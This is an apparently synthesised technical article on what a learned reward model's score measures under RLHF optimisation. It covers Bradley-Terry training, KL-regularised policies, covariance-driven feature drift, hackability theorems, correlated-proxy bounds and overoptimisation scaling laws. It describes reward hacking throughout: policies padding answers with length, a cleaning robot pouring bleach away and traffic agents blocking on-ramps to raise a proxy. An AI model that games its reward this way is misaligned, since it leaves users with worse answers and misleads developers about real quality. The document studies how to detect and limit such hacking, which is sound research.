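# What a Learned Reward Model's Score Measures When Optimisation Exploits Only Some of Its Features

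## How a reward model produces a score, and three things the score could measure

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score. Developers of language models train it on judgments about answers, usually people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, and then use it in place of those people because it can score far more answers than they can read. This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Software can often check answers in mathematics and programming directly, but it cannot do this for open-ended requests. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) notes that reward models trained on preferences remain attractive for such requests.

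The score is a measurable proxy for the quality the designers want, which the literature calls the true reward. It depends on many features of an answer, such as its correctness, length, layout and how confident it sounds. Training a language model to score higher mostly changes the features that are easiest to change. A rise in the average score therefore doesn't show which features changed, or whether the true reward changed with them. What the rise does show depends on whether the score's meaning comes from what developers trained it to predict, what it correlates with, or what happens to answers when training pushes it up. It also depends on which measurements can distinguish these possibilities.

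### From a choice between two answers to a number

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on the answers of 21 language models. The prompt is "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered in 33 words, naming Cyril Ramaphosa, cautioning that political positions can change and suggesting that the user check recent sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

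Training a reward model on this comparison uses only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. GPT-4's answer was correct at the time, while the other was years out of date. GPT-4's answer was also sixteen times as long, more cautious and written in full sentences, and the three texts alone do not show which of these differences decided the choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about preference training in general. The training objective covers only the label, not the qualities that decided it or their relative importance, so the network has to rely on patterns across many similar pairs. The label also depends on the annotators' instructions. According to *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), these generally specify in detail which styles or values to prioritise, so "preferred" may mean different things in different datasets.

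To build the reward model, developers usually start from a pretrained language model and remove its final layer, the part that predicts the next word. The rest of the network still turns a text into a long list of numbers at each position. The list at the last position, the final hidden state, serves as a summary $\phi(x, y)$ of the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model it has 4,096 entries. A new layer multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results:

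$$r(x, y) = \eta_1 \phi_1(x, y) + \eta_2 \phi_2(x, y) + \dots + \eta_{4096}\, \phi_{4096}(x, y)$$

That sum is the score. Training adjusts the weights $\eta$ and the network underneath them together, so the summary also changes to suit the task.

A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, links scores to choices. It sets the probability that an annotator prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ at

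$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

For each pair in the data, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choice the annotator actually made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

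Skywork, which publishes open reward models, includes in their documentation a word problem about sharing nine apples among three people. One answer correctly divides by three. The other leaves out one of the three people and concludes that each person gets four apples. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model scores the right answer at 0.5625 and the wrong one at −8.5. The gap is 9.0625, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the right answer is $1/(1 + e^{-9.0625})$, or about 0.9999. If the annotator did choose it, the loss is close to 0.0001 and this pair barely affects training. If the annotator chose the wrong answer, the loss is about 9, and training adjusts the model strongly to close the gap.

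Some reward models target correctness instead of preference. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes outcome reward models, which learn from solutions marked correct or incorrect and output a probability of correctness, and process reward models, which grade each step of the reasoning. Lambert adds that developers can train an ordinary preference-style reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, using the Bradley-Terry loss and treating the correct solution as the preferred one.

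### What the comparisons leave open

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a single score means nothing on its own. Skywork's smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on the same collection of about 80,000 pairs, gives the correct apple answer 13.6875 and the other −9.1875. The larger model ranks the two answers in the same order but gives the correct one only about half a point.

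The arbitrary constant in a model's scores can also differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any function of the prompt to the score leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A reward model could add 10 to the score of every answer to prompts about South African politics, subtract 10 for prompts about apples, and fit the data equally well. So if an answer to one prompt scores 3 and an answer to another scores 1, the comparisons don't show that the first answer is better. Comparing answers across prompts would remove some of this freedom. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the mathematics allows such comparisons, though standard datasets only compare answers to the same prompt. In practice, scores may still be comparable across prompts. Meta's developers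 report in *Llama 2* (2023) that their reward models' scores were well calibrated against human ratings on a seven-point scale, and they took this as grounds for scoring answers one at a time. But the loss does not enforce this calibration, so it has to be checked for each new model.

The second gap, which matters more for what follows, is that the comparisons constrain the score only on the kinds of answers that annotators compared. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can often fit the same data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. When the score is a weighted sum, the data determine only the combinations of weights that affect score differences in the compared pairs, as Liu and colleagues explain. If the more accurate answer is also the longer one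 in every pair, adding more such pairs cannot determine how to divide the credit between accuracy and length. It is still reasonable for the network to give length some of the credit, because length does predict which answer annotators chose. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes reward models as learning surface cues that "genuinely predict the chosen response" in their training data. The problem arises only when the model scores answers in which the cue no longer accompanies the quality.

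### How developers put the score to use

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, which does not change the language model (called the policy in reinforcement learning). The policy produces $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy produces a group of answers to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and reinforces the answers that score above the average. The subtraction also cancels any constant that the reward model adds to every score for that prompt, so the constant doesn't affect training, though it may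 confuse a person reading raw scores.

Developers seldom maximise the score alone. They keep a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the new policy $\pi$ for moving away from it:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] \; - \; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The last term is the KL divergence. It averages, over the new policy's own answers, the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become than it was under the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues give the main reason for the charge: it keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate. The number $\beta$ sets the price, and the policy that solves the problem exactly has a simple form:

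$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \; \propto \; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The factor depends only on the total score, so two points gained through length raise an answer's probability as much as two points gained through accuracy.

Rescaling the scores can change the policy, although adding a constant to all of them does not. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying all scores by a number has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce different policies.

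The exponential can make rare mistakes common. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain kind of bad answer once in 10,000 times, and the reward model wrongly scores it five points above everything else. With $\beta = 1$, the optimised policy gives that kind of answer about 1.5% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, it does so about 69% of the time. Best-of-n has a similar effect. With $n = 16$, it selects a bad answer on fewer than one prompt in 500, and with $n = 10{,}000$, on about 63% of them. Lowering $\beta$ and raising $n$ both increase optimisation pressure.

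A test of the reward model on 1,000 answers from the reference policy would most likely have contained no example of this mistake. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two distributions to account for such cases. The audit distribution is the fixed set of prompts and answers used to test a reward model, such as a public benchmark. The policy-induced distribution consists of the answers a policy gives, and here that policy is the optimised one. According to *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026), judging a reward model by the policy it produces amounts to weighting its errors exponentially towards high-scoring answers. Accuracy on an audit set does not weight errors this way. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites several works that blame the reward model's shortcomings when its reported performance does not correlate with that of the policy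 trained on it.

Raising the score without raising the true reward is usually called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how it usually develops. Early in training, a high score goes with real quality. Stronger optimisation then moves the policy towards answers that were scarce in the reward model's training data, where superficial correlates of quality mostly determine the score.

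### Three senses of "what the score measures"

In one sense, a score measures its training target, which is what the model was trained to predict. For a preference-trained model, the target is the probability that annotators like those who supplied the data, working under the same instructions, would choose one answer over another. Meta's developers named their helpfulness and safety reward models after their targets. Training fixes the target, so later changes to prompts or policy don't alter it. How closely the network predicts the target is a separate question, which developers usually check on pairs held back from training.

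The question may also be about correlation: which features go with high scores on some given set of answers? Lamparth and colleagues make this precise with a quantity they call linear reliance. They choose a list of features $\Phi$, such as length and expressed confidence, and find the weighted sum of those features that comes closest to the score on the audit distribution $\mu$:

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\Phi \Phi^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\Phi\, r]$$

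This is ordinary least-squares regression, and each entry of $g$ is the weight on one feature. $g$ depends on the score, the features and the distribution together, not on the reward model alone. If all the answers are about 30 words long, length can explain almost none of the variation in scores. If we add a batch of two-word answers like "Jacob Zuma", length may explain a good deal of it, even though the network's parameters haven't changed.

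Finally, the question may be about what optimisation does: when a developer drives the score up, what changes in the answers? To find out, one measures a feature $\phi_j$ in the answers of the optimised policy and in those of the reference policy and takes the difference of the averages:

$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big[\phi_j(x, y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\phi_j(x, y)\big]$$

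Lamparth and colleagues call a difference of this kind "induced drift", and they measure it between the policies optimised before and after a repair to the reward model. Drift depends on the reward model, but also on the prompts, the optimisation pressure and the behaviour of the reference policy. A feature counts as exploited if its drift accounts for a substantial part of the rise in the score.

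A made-up case shows how far the three can differ. Annotators compare answers for helpfulness, and in their data each extra point of helpfulness comes with 100 extra words, because more helpful answers explain more steps. The trained score gives one point for each point of helpfulness and half a point for each 100 words. It orders every pair in the data correctly, as would any other two positive weights that add up to 1.5. Its target is helpfulness, but on the audit set it correlates equally with helpfulness and length, because the two always increase together there. A developer then optimises a policy that can easily add 300 words of repetition but cannot easily become more helpful. The score rises by 1.5 points, as much as it would for one extra point of helpfulness on the audit set, but the drift is all in length.

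With a different policy, the same reward model could have done what its developers hoped. If the reference policy had often left out a step it could supply, restoring that step would have been an easy way to gain the same 1.5 points, and the answers would have become more helpful as well as longer. The reward model's training data, weights and audit results are the same in both cases, which differ only in what each policy could easily change.

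## The cleaning robot and a two-feature score: how an optimiser picks features

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a much simpler system than a language model to show when a flawed proxy can do harm. A household robot chooses which rooms to clean from an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its total reward is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. The designer can get the proxy wrong by leaving rooms out or giving them the wrong weights.

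| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Can the proxy reverse the true order? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone gets 1 and the other two rooms get 0, but their true values are 1 and 2 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: attic and bedroom get 2 and the kitchen alone gets 1, but their true values are 2.5 and 3 |

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that they put in opposite orders:

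$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Here $J$ is a policy's expected total reward. Roughly, designers can leave out details as long as the omitted details together matter no more than any single detail they keep. Leaving out only the kitchen passes this test, but leaving out the bedroom as well fails it.

The harmless cases in the table depend on the robot either always or never cleaning a given room. If it can clean each room with some probability, even the proxy in the first row is hackable. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, so its proxy and true totals are both 0.5. A second policy cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. Its proxy total is lower, at 0.4, but its true total is higher, at 1.4.

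Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives all policies the same value. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing. If two sets of weights point in different directions, some small change in those frequencies raises one total and lowers the other, and a policy with freely adjustable probabilities can make that change. The result still holds among policies that already do well on the proxy, because small changes are possible there too. Useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite list of policies. But a language model gives every possible answer some probability, and training can adjust those probabilities by any amount, so the policies it can reach don't form a finite list.

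Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". This result is weaker than it sounds, because their theorem shows that a harmful change exists, not that training would find it. Their definition also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true one, such as an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, and these need no safeguard. Predicting what optimisation will do requires knowing what the policy can change and how hard each change is to make.

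### Attributes that compete for the same resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model the case in which improving one thing uses up what another needs. They describe the world by $L$ attributes and assume that a person's utility increases with every one of them. A constraint limits how much of everything is possible at once, so raising any attribute leaves less room for the others. The designer gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of the attributes. The robot then improves the proxy step by step, within the constraint, until it reaches the highest possible value or gets arbitrarily close to it. They assume nothing else about the robot's path.

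If this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum, because the robot could still convert anything above the minimum into something the proxy counts. Whether this is a disaster depends on the person's utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum. Diminishing returns are the natural way to meet the first condition. As an attribute increases, each further unit of resources spent on it adds less utility, so a trade that was worth making at first becomes a bad one.

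Their example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than well-being. The system starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement quality and 6.4 units each of diversity and well-being, then shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first. As all four attributes approach 5, the proxy rises from 6 to 10 and utility rises from 18.8 to its maximum of 20. If the shift continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, the proxy rises to its maximum of 14.1 and utility falls to 14.1.

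Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. If the robot holds all the omitted attributes constant, every gain in a suitable proxy is an equal gain in utility. Alternatively, the person can keep revising the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most, which works if the robot wastes no resources and doesn't move too far between revisions. Both remedies require someone to track attributes that the designer left out because they were hard to list or measure.

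Something similar can happen within a single answer. In a 100-word answer, more words of reassurance leave fewer for caveats. But the model covers only proxies that omit things people want, not scores that also reward something people don't want. Its robot also optimises without limit, whereas developers of language models usually penalise distance from the reference policy.

### How fast each feature moves

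With that penalty, the optimal policy has the exponential form given earlier. We write $t = 1/\beta$ for the strength of optimisation and $\pi_t$ for the policy it produces, so $\pi_0$ is the reference policy. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points out that these policies achieve the best possible trade-off between score and KL divergence, which many reinforcement learning methods aim for.

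Now take any measurable property $f$ of an answer. Its average under $\pi_t$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_t[f] = \frac{\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,t\, r(x, y)} f(x, y)}{\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,t\, r(x, y)}}$$

Differentiating the numerator brings down a factor of $r$, and so does differentiating the denominator. The quotient rule then gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\, \mathbb{E}_t[f] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_t[f\, r] - \mathbb{E}_t[f]\, \mathbb{E}_t[r] \;=\; \text{Cov}_t(f, r)$$

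As optimisation gets stronger, the average of any quantity $f$ changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the score, taken over the answers the policy currently gives. If $f$ is the score itself, this covariance is the score's variance, which is never negative, so the average score never falls. If $f$ is the true reward, its average rises as long as better answers tend to score higher among those the policy currently gives.

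When the score is a weighted sum of features, $r = \sum_j w_j \phi_j$, the identity also divides up the gain. Feature $j$ contributes $w_j \text{Cov}_t(\phi_j, r)$ to the rate at which the score rises. If the features don't correlate with each other, this is

$$w_j^2\, \text{Var}_t(\phi_j)$$

A feature's share of the gain therefore depends on its weight and on how much it varies between answers to the same prompt. A reward model could put a very large weight on correctness, but if the policy always gets a certain question wrong, correctness doesn't vary and adds nothing to the gain on that question. Length varies on nearly every question. An audit set with answers from many language models may contain far more variation in correctness than any one policy can produce. A regression on that set can therefore make correctness look like the main influence on the score when optimisation will mostly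 change length.

A feature can also change during optimisation without having any weight in the score. Suppose the reward model responds only to length, and longer answers contain more bullet points. Bullet points then correlate with the score, so they become more common too. A change in a feature is evidence that it correlated with a higher score, but showing that the reward model responds to it requires another test, for example changing only that feature and scoring the answer again.

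### A worked example with quality and length

The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. A policy's answers to a prompt vary in quality $q$ and in length $l$. Length is in hundreds of words above or below the reference policy's average. Under the reference policy both are normally distributed around zero and independent of each other, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for quality and 2 for length. The score is

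$$r = q + 0.3\, l$$

Quality has more than three times the weight of length. Exponential reweighting moves the mean of a normal distribution and leaves its spread alone, so the covariances stay constant and each mean moves in a straight line:

| Feature | Weight | Variance | Change in mean | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04$t$ | 0.04$t$ |
| Length | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2$t$ | 0.36$t$ |

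The score rises by $0.40t$, and length supplies 90% of the rise.

Length also uses up most of the KL divergence that the penalty allows. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the KL divergence for small $t$ as about half of $t^2$ times the variance of the score. This is exact for normal distributions. Here it equals $0.2t^2$, and length accounts for nine-tenths of that. Quality still rises by $0.04t$, as it would if length had no weight, but optimising a score that measured only quality could raise it about 3.2 times as much for the same KL divergence.

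In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) analyses the case where the two features are not independent, using the score $\alpha q + (1 - \alpha)s$, where $q$ is quality and $s$ is a spurious feature. Optimising this score instead of $\alpha q$ alone multiplies the probability of each quality level by an extra factor, the average of $e^{(1-\alpha)st}$ among reference answers of that quality. If $s$ is independent of quality, the factor is the same at every level and cancels out when the probabilities are normalised. If poor answers tend to have more of $s$, the factor favours poor answers, and a larger $t$ makes this worse.

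So far longer answers have wasted effort without doing any damage. Suppose now that users like answers somewhat longer than average but dislike very long ones:

$$R = q + 0.1\, l - 0.05\, l^2$$

For a given quality, the best length is 100 words above the reference average. The mean of $l$ under $\pi_t$ is $1.2t$ and its variance stays at 4, so the mean of $l^2$ grows from 4 to $4 + 1.44t^2$. The true reward therefore changes by

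$$0.04t + 0.12t - 0.05 \times 1.44\, t^2 = 0.16t - 0.072t^2$$

| $t$ | Extra words | Rise in score | Change in true reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60 | 0.20 | +0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1.11 | 133 | 0.44 | +0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2.22 | 267 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 3.00 | 360 | 1.20 | −0.17 | 1.80 |

The true reward peaks near $t = 1.11$, a point that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the hacking threshold, and returns to its starting value near $t = 2.22$. The score rises at the same rate throughout, and length accounts for 90% of that rise both before and after the true reward peaks. Knowing which feature a policy has exploited therefore doesn't tell us whether users are better or worse off unless we also measure what they think of answers at the new length.

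### Why wrong weights alone do not cause a reversal

Without the squared term, the true reward is $q + 0.1l$. The score still gives length three times its true weight, but the true reward rises by $0.16t$ for as long as optimisation continues. This is because its covariance with the score is 0.16 under the reference policy, and reweighting normal distributions doesn't change covariances. More generally, if the score and the true reward are both weighted sums of any number of jointly normal features, and are positively correlated at the start, the true reward always keeps rising, though slowly if the correlation is weak.

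This pair is still hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, because a policy could write 100 more words and lose 0.2 in quality, which would raise the score by 0.1 and lower the true reward by 0.1. The exponential policy never makes that trade because it does better by writing answers that are both longer and slightly higher in quality. The hackability theorem leaves open whether an optimiser will make such a trade when one is possible.

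The true reward falls only if its covariance with the score becomes negative as the policy moves. Curvature causes this in the example, because extra length raises the true reward at first and lowers it later. Rare, extreme scores can also cause it. One example is the kind of bad answer from the previous section, which the reference policy gives once in 10,000 times and the reward model wrongly scores five points above the average answer. Suppose its true reward is one point below average, and the score equals the true reward on all other answers, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation between score and true reward is then about 0.96 under the reference policy, but their covariance turns negative before $t$ reaches 1, when the bad answer makes up only about 1% of answers.

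The third possibility is that optimisation makes the policy give answers that the reference policy almost never gives. A correlation measured on the reference policy's answers is then no evidence that the correlation holds for the new ones.

### Defining hacking by correlation

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, gives a simple example of a proxy that works only under normal behaviour. A designer might notice that a cleaning robot's success is ordinarily proportional to the amount of bleach it uses. If the designer then rewards the robot for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

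Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a definition on this idea. A score is a correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward, $\rho$, is above zero under the reference policy:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(r, R)}{\sigma_r\, \sigma_R} > 0$$

Here $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the score and the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. The condition on the proxy rules out a score that was bad from the start, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The comparison with the reference policy sets a threshold that matters to developers in practice, since below it they would have done better not to optimise. In the worked example, $\rho$ is about 0.63, and hacking in this sense begins at $t = 2.22$, after overoptimisation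 begins at $t = 1.11$.

One of their tests uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is based on short commutes. The two correlate under ordinary driving. A policy trained on average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. The true reward falls from −2,280 to −57,380. Human drivers almost never stop permanently on a ramp, so ordinary driving gave hardly any evidence of how the proxy would score it.

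To prevent this, Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true reward. For single answers, and with $\Delta$ for a change from the reference policy, it is

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\rho} \left( \frac{\Delta r}{\sigma_r} - \sqrt{(1 - \rho^2)\, \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})} \right), \qquad \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right]$$

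The proof splits the standardised score into $\rho$ times the standardised true reward and a remainder. The remainder has variance $1 - \rho^2$ under the reference policy, and the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, limits how far the remainder's average can move. If the average score rises by more than this limit, the average true reward must have risen too.

In the worked example, $\chi^2$ is $e^{0.4t^2} - 1$. The right-hand side is highest near $t = 0.93$, where it guarantees a gain in true reward of 0.057, and the actual gain is 0.086. The guaranteed gain falls to zero near $t = 1.54$, well before the true reward returns to its starting level. A developer who knew $\rho$ and the two standard deviations, but nothing about users' dislike of very long answers, could have used this bound to stop near the best point.

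The formula gives a reason to maximise the score minus a multiple of the square root of $\chi^2$, instead of using the usual KL penalty. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. When the one-in-10,000 mistake rises to 1.5% of answers, it adds about 0.08 to the KL divergence and about 2.2 to the chi-squared divergence. The new penalty is therefore much larger for answers that used to be very rare.

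For systems that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing the situations that policies reach, not just the actions they choose in each situation. In a simulator of insulin treatment, small changes in each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising differences in actions produced policies slightly worse than the reference policy. A chi-squared penalty on situations and actions together improved the true reward from −72,600 to −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward itself. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of comparison are equivalent.

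The language-model result is less impressive. A small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Optimisation without a penalty lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. With the best KL penalty it reached 16.81, and with the best chi-squared penalty 16.94. That 0.13 difference is smaller than the variation between KL runs, though the chi-squared runs varied less. The experimenters also used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty, which a developer normally can't do. They did not train a policy on the larger reward model for comparison, because they found that enough optimisation could hack that model too.

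Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, but the guarantee's lower limit never rises above zero, so a cautious developer would gain nothing. A more important limitation is that using the guarantee requires knowing $\rho$, and estimating it takes true-reward judgments on the reference policy's answers.

### Allowing for every true reward that fits

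Many different true rewards have the same correlation with a given score. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They find this worst case exactly:

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R} \;\geq\; \rho\, \frac{\Delta r}{\sigma_r} - \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\, \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \left(\frac{\Delta r}{\sigma_r}\right)^2}$$

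Unlike the earlier limit, this one excludes movement that merely raises the score and counts only the rest of the divergence as suspicious. In the worked example, this raises the best guaranteed gain from 0.057 to 0.070, but the guarantee still ends at the same point, near $t = 1.54$.

The worst case over all possible rewards can be far-fetched, so Liu and colleagues add a version for designers who know which features matter but not how much. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of listed features with unknown, non-negative weights, and search for the weights that would make the current policy look worst. In the traffic simulator, for example, the features include speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The resulting weights indicate which features leave the proxy most open to exploitation.

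Across Liu and colleagues' tests, both versions had better worst-case results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. The version with listed features did best when the true reward consisted of those features, and less well when it included others. They did not try that version on language models, because the proxy and the true reward in that test each consisted of a single feature. They also had to choose $\rho$ by trying several values, which ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin treatment in the final choices. The worst case has no limit for behaviour that the reference policy never produces, so they left such behaviour out of the worst-case results and reported its frequency separately.

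The worked example shows that the method's result depends heavily on which features the designer lists. If the designer lists quality and length but not the square of length, every true reward they can write down is a weighted sum of two normal features. Any such reward that correlates positively with the score rises forever along the path of exponential policies. The method would therefore not stop on that path, even at $t = 3$, where users are already worse off than at the start.

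### What these models leave out

All of these models start with features that somebody has already named. A reward model for language has thousands of internal features, and finding out which properties of an answer they track is a research problem. These models also treat the true reward as one fixed function, but users disagree about how long a good answer should be and may change their minds after reading many long ones.

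The exponential policy is also an idealisation. It assigns the right probability to every possible answer, whereas actual training uses only the answers the policy produces. In a run that samples eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts, a mistake that occurs on average once in 10,000 answers has a little more than an even chance of appearing. Training cannot reinforce a mistake that never appears, however high it would have scored. When a mistake does appear, reinforcing it may affect much more than the answers to that prompt, because a language model uses the same parameters for all its answers. For example, reinforcing a long answer about South African politics can lengthen answers about apples. The covariance identity treats each prompt separately, so it does not account for this effect.

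The models also cannot predict where a particular language model's true reward will peak, because that depends on covariances among answers the language model has not yet given. Finding the peak requires an experiment in which the true reward can be measured.

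## Experiments with a known true reward: when the score stops tracking it

To find where the true reward starts to fall, researchers have to measure it for many policies, each optimised a little further than the last. Using human judges for this is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Many later experiments use the same design.

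### A reward model in place of the annotators

Gao and colleagues took a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences and treated its score as the true reward. They call this model the gold model. A policy wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 of these comparisons, set a tenth aside for testing, and used the rest to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model and scored the results with the gold model.

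One of their prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table gives some of the answers that best-of-$n$ selected using a reward model with 12 million parameters.

| $n$ | Selected answer | Small model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused paragraph about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
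| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score jumps around on a single prompt like this one, but its average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

### Two formulas for the gold score

Gao and colleagues write the average gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

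The gold score starts at zero and is measured in standard deviations. In the best-of-$n$ formula, $\alpha$ is the initial slope and $\beta$ sets how quickly the curve bends down. The true reward in the previous section's worked example of quality and length has the same form, about $d\,(0.358 - 0.36d)$.

For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Gao and colleagues plot their fitted coefficients but do not print them, so the following curve uses the illustrative values $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$:

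| $n$ | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The peak is at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$, with height $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$. Most of the gain comes from the first 16 samples, and the decline after the peak is slow because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, where the formula still predicted the gold score well.

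The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, again chosen for illustration, the peak is at a KL divergence of 20 and a gold score of 0.90. Lowering $\beta$ by 10%, to 0.18, moves the peak to a KL divergence of 35 and a gold score of 1.07, so a developer would need a very accurate estimate of $\beta$ to predict when to stop. The formula can't hold at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite.

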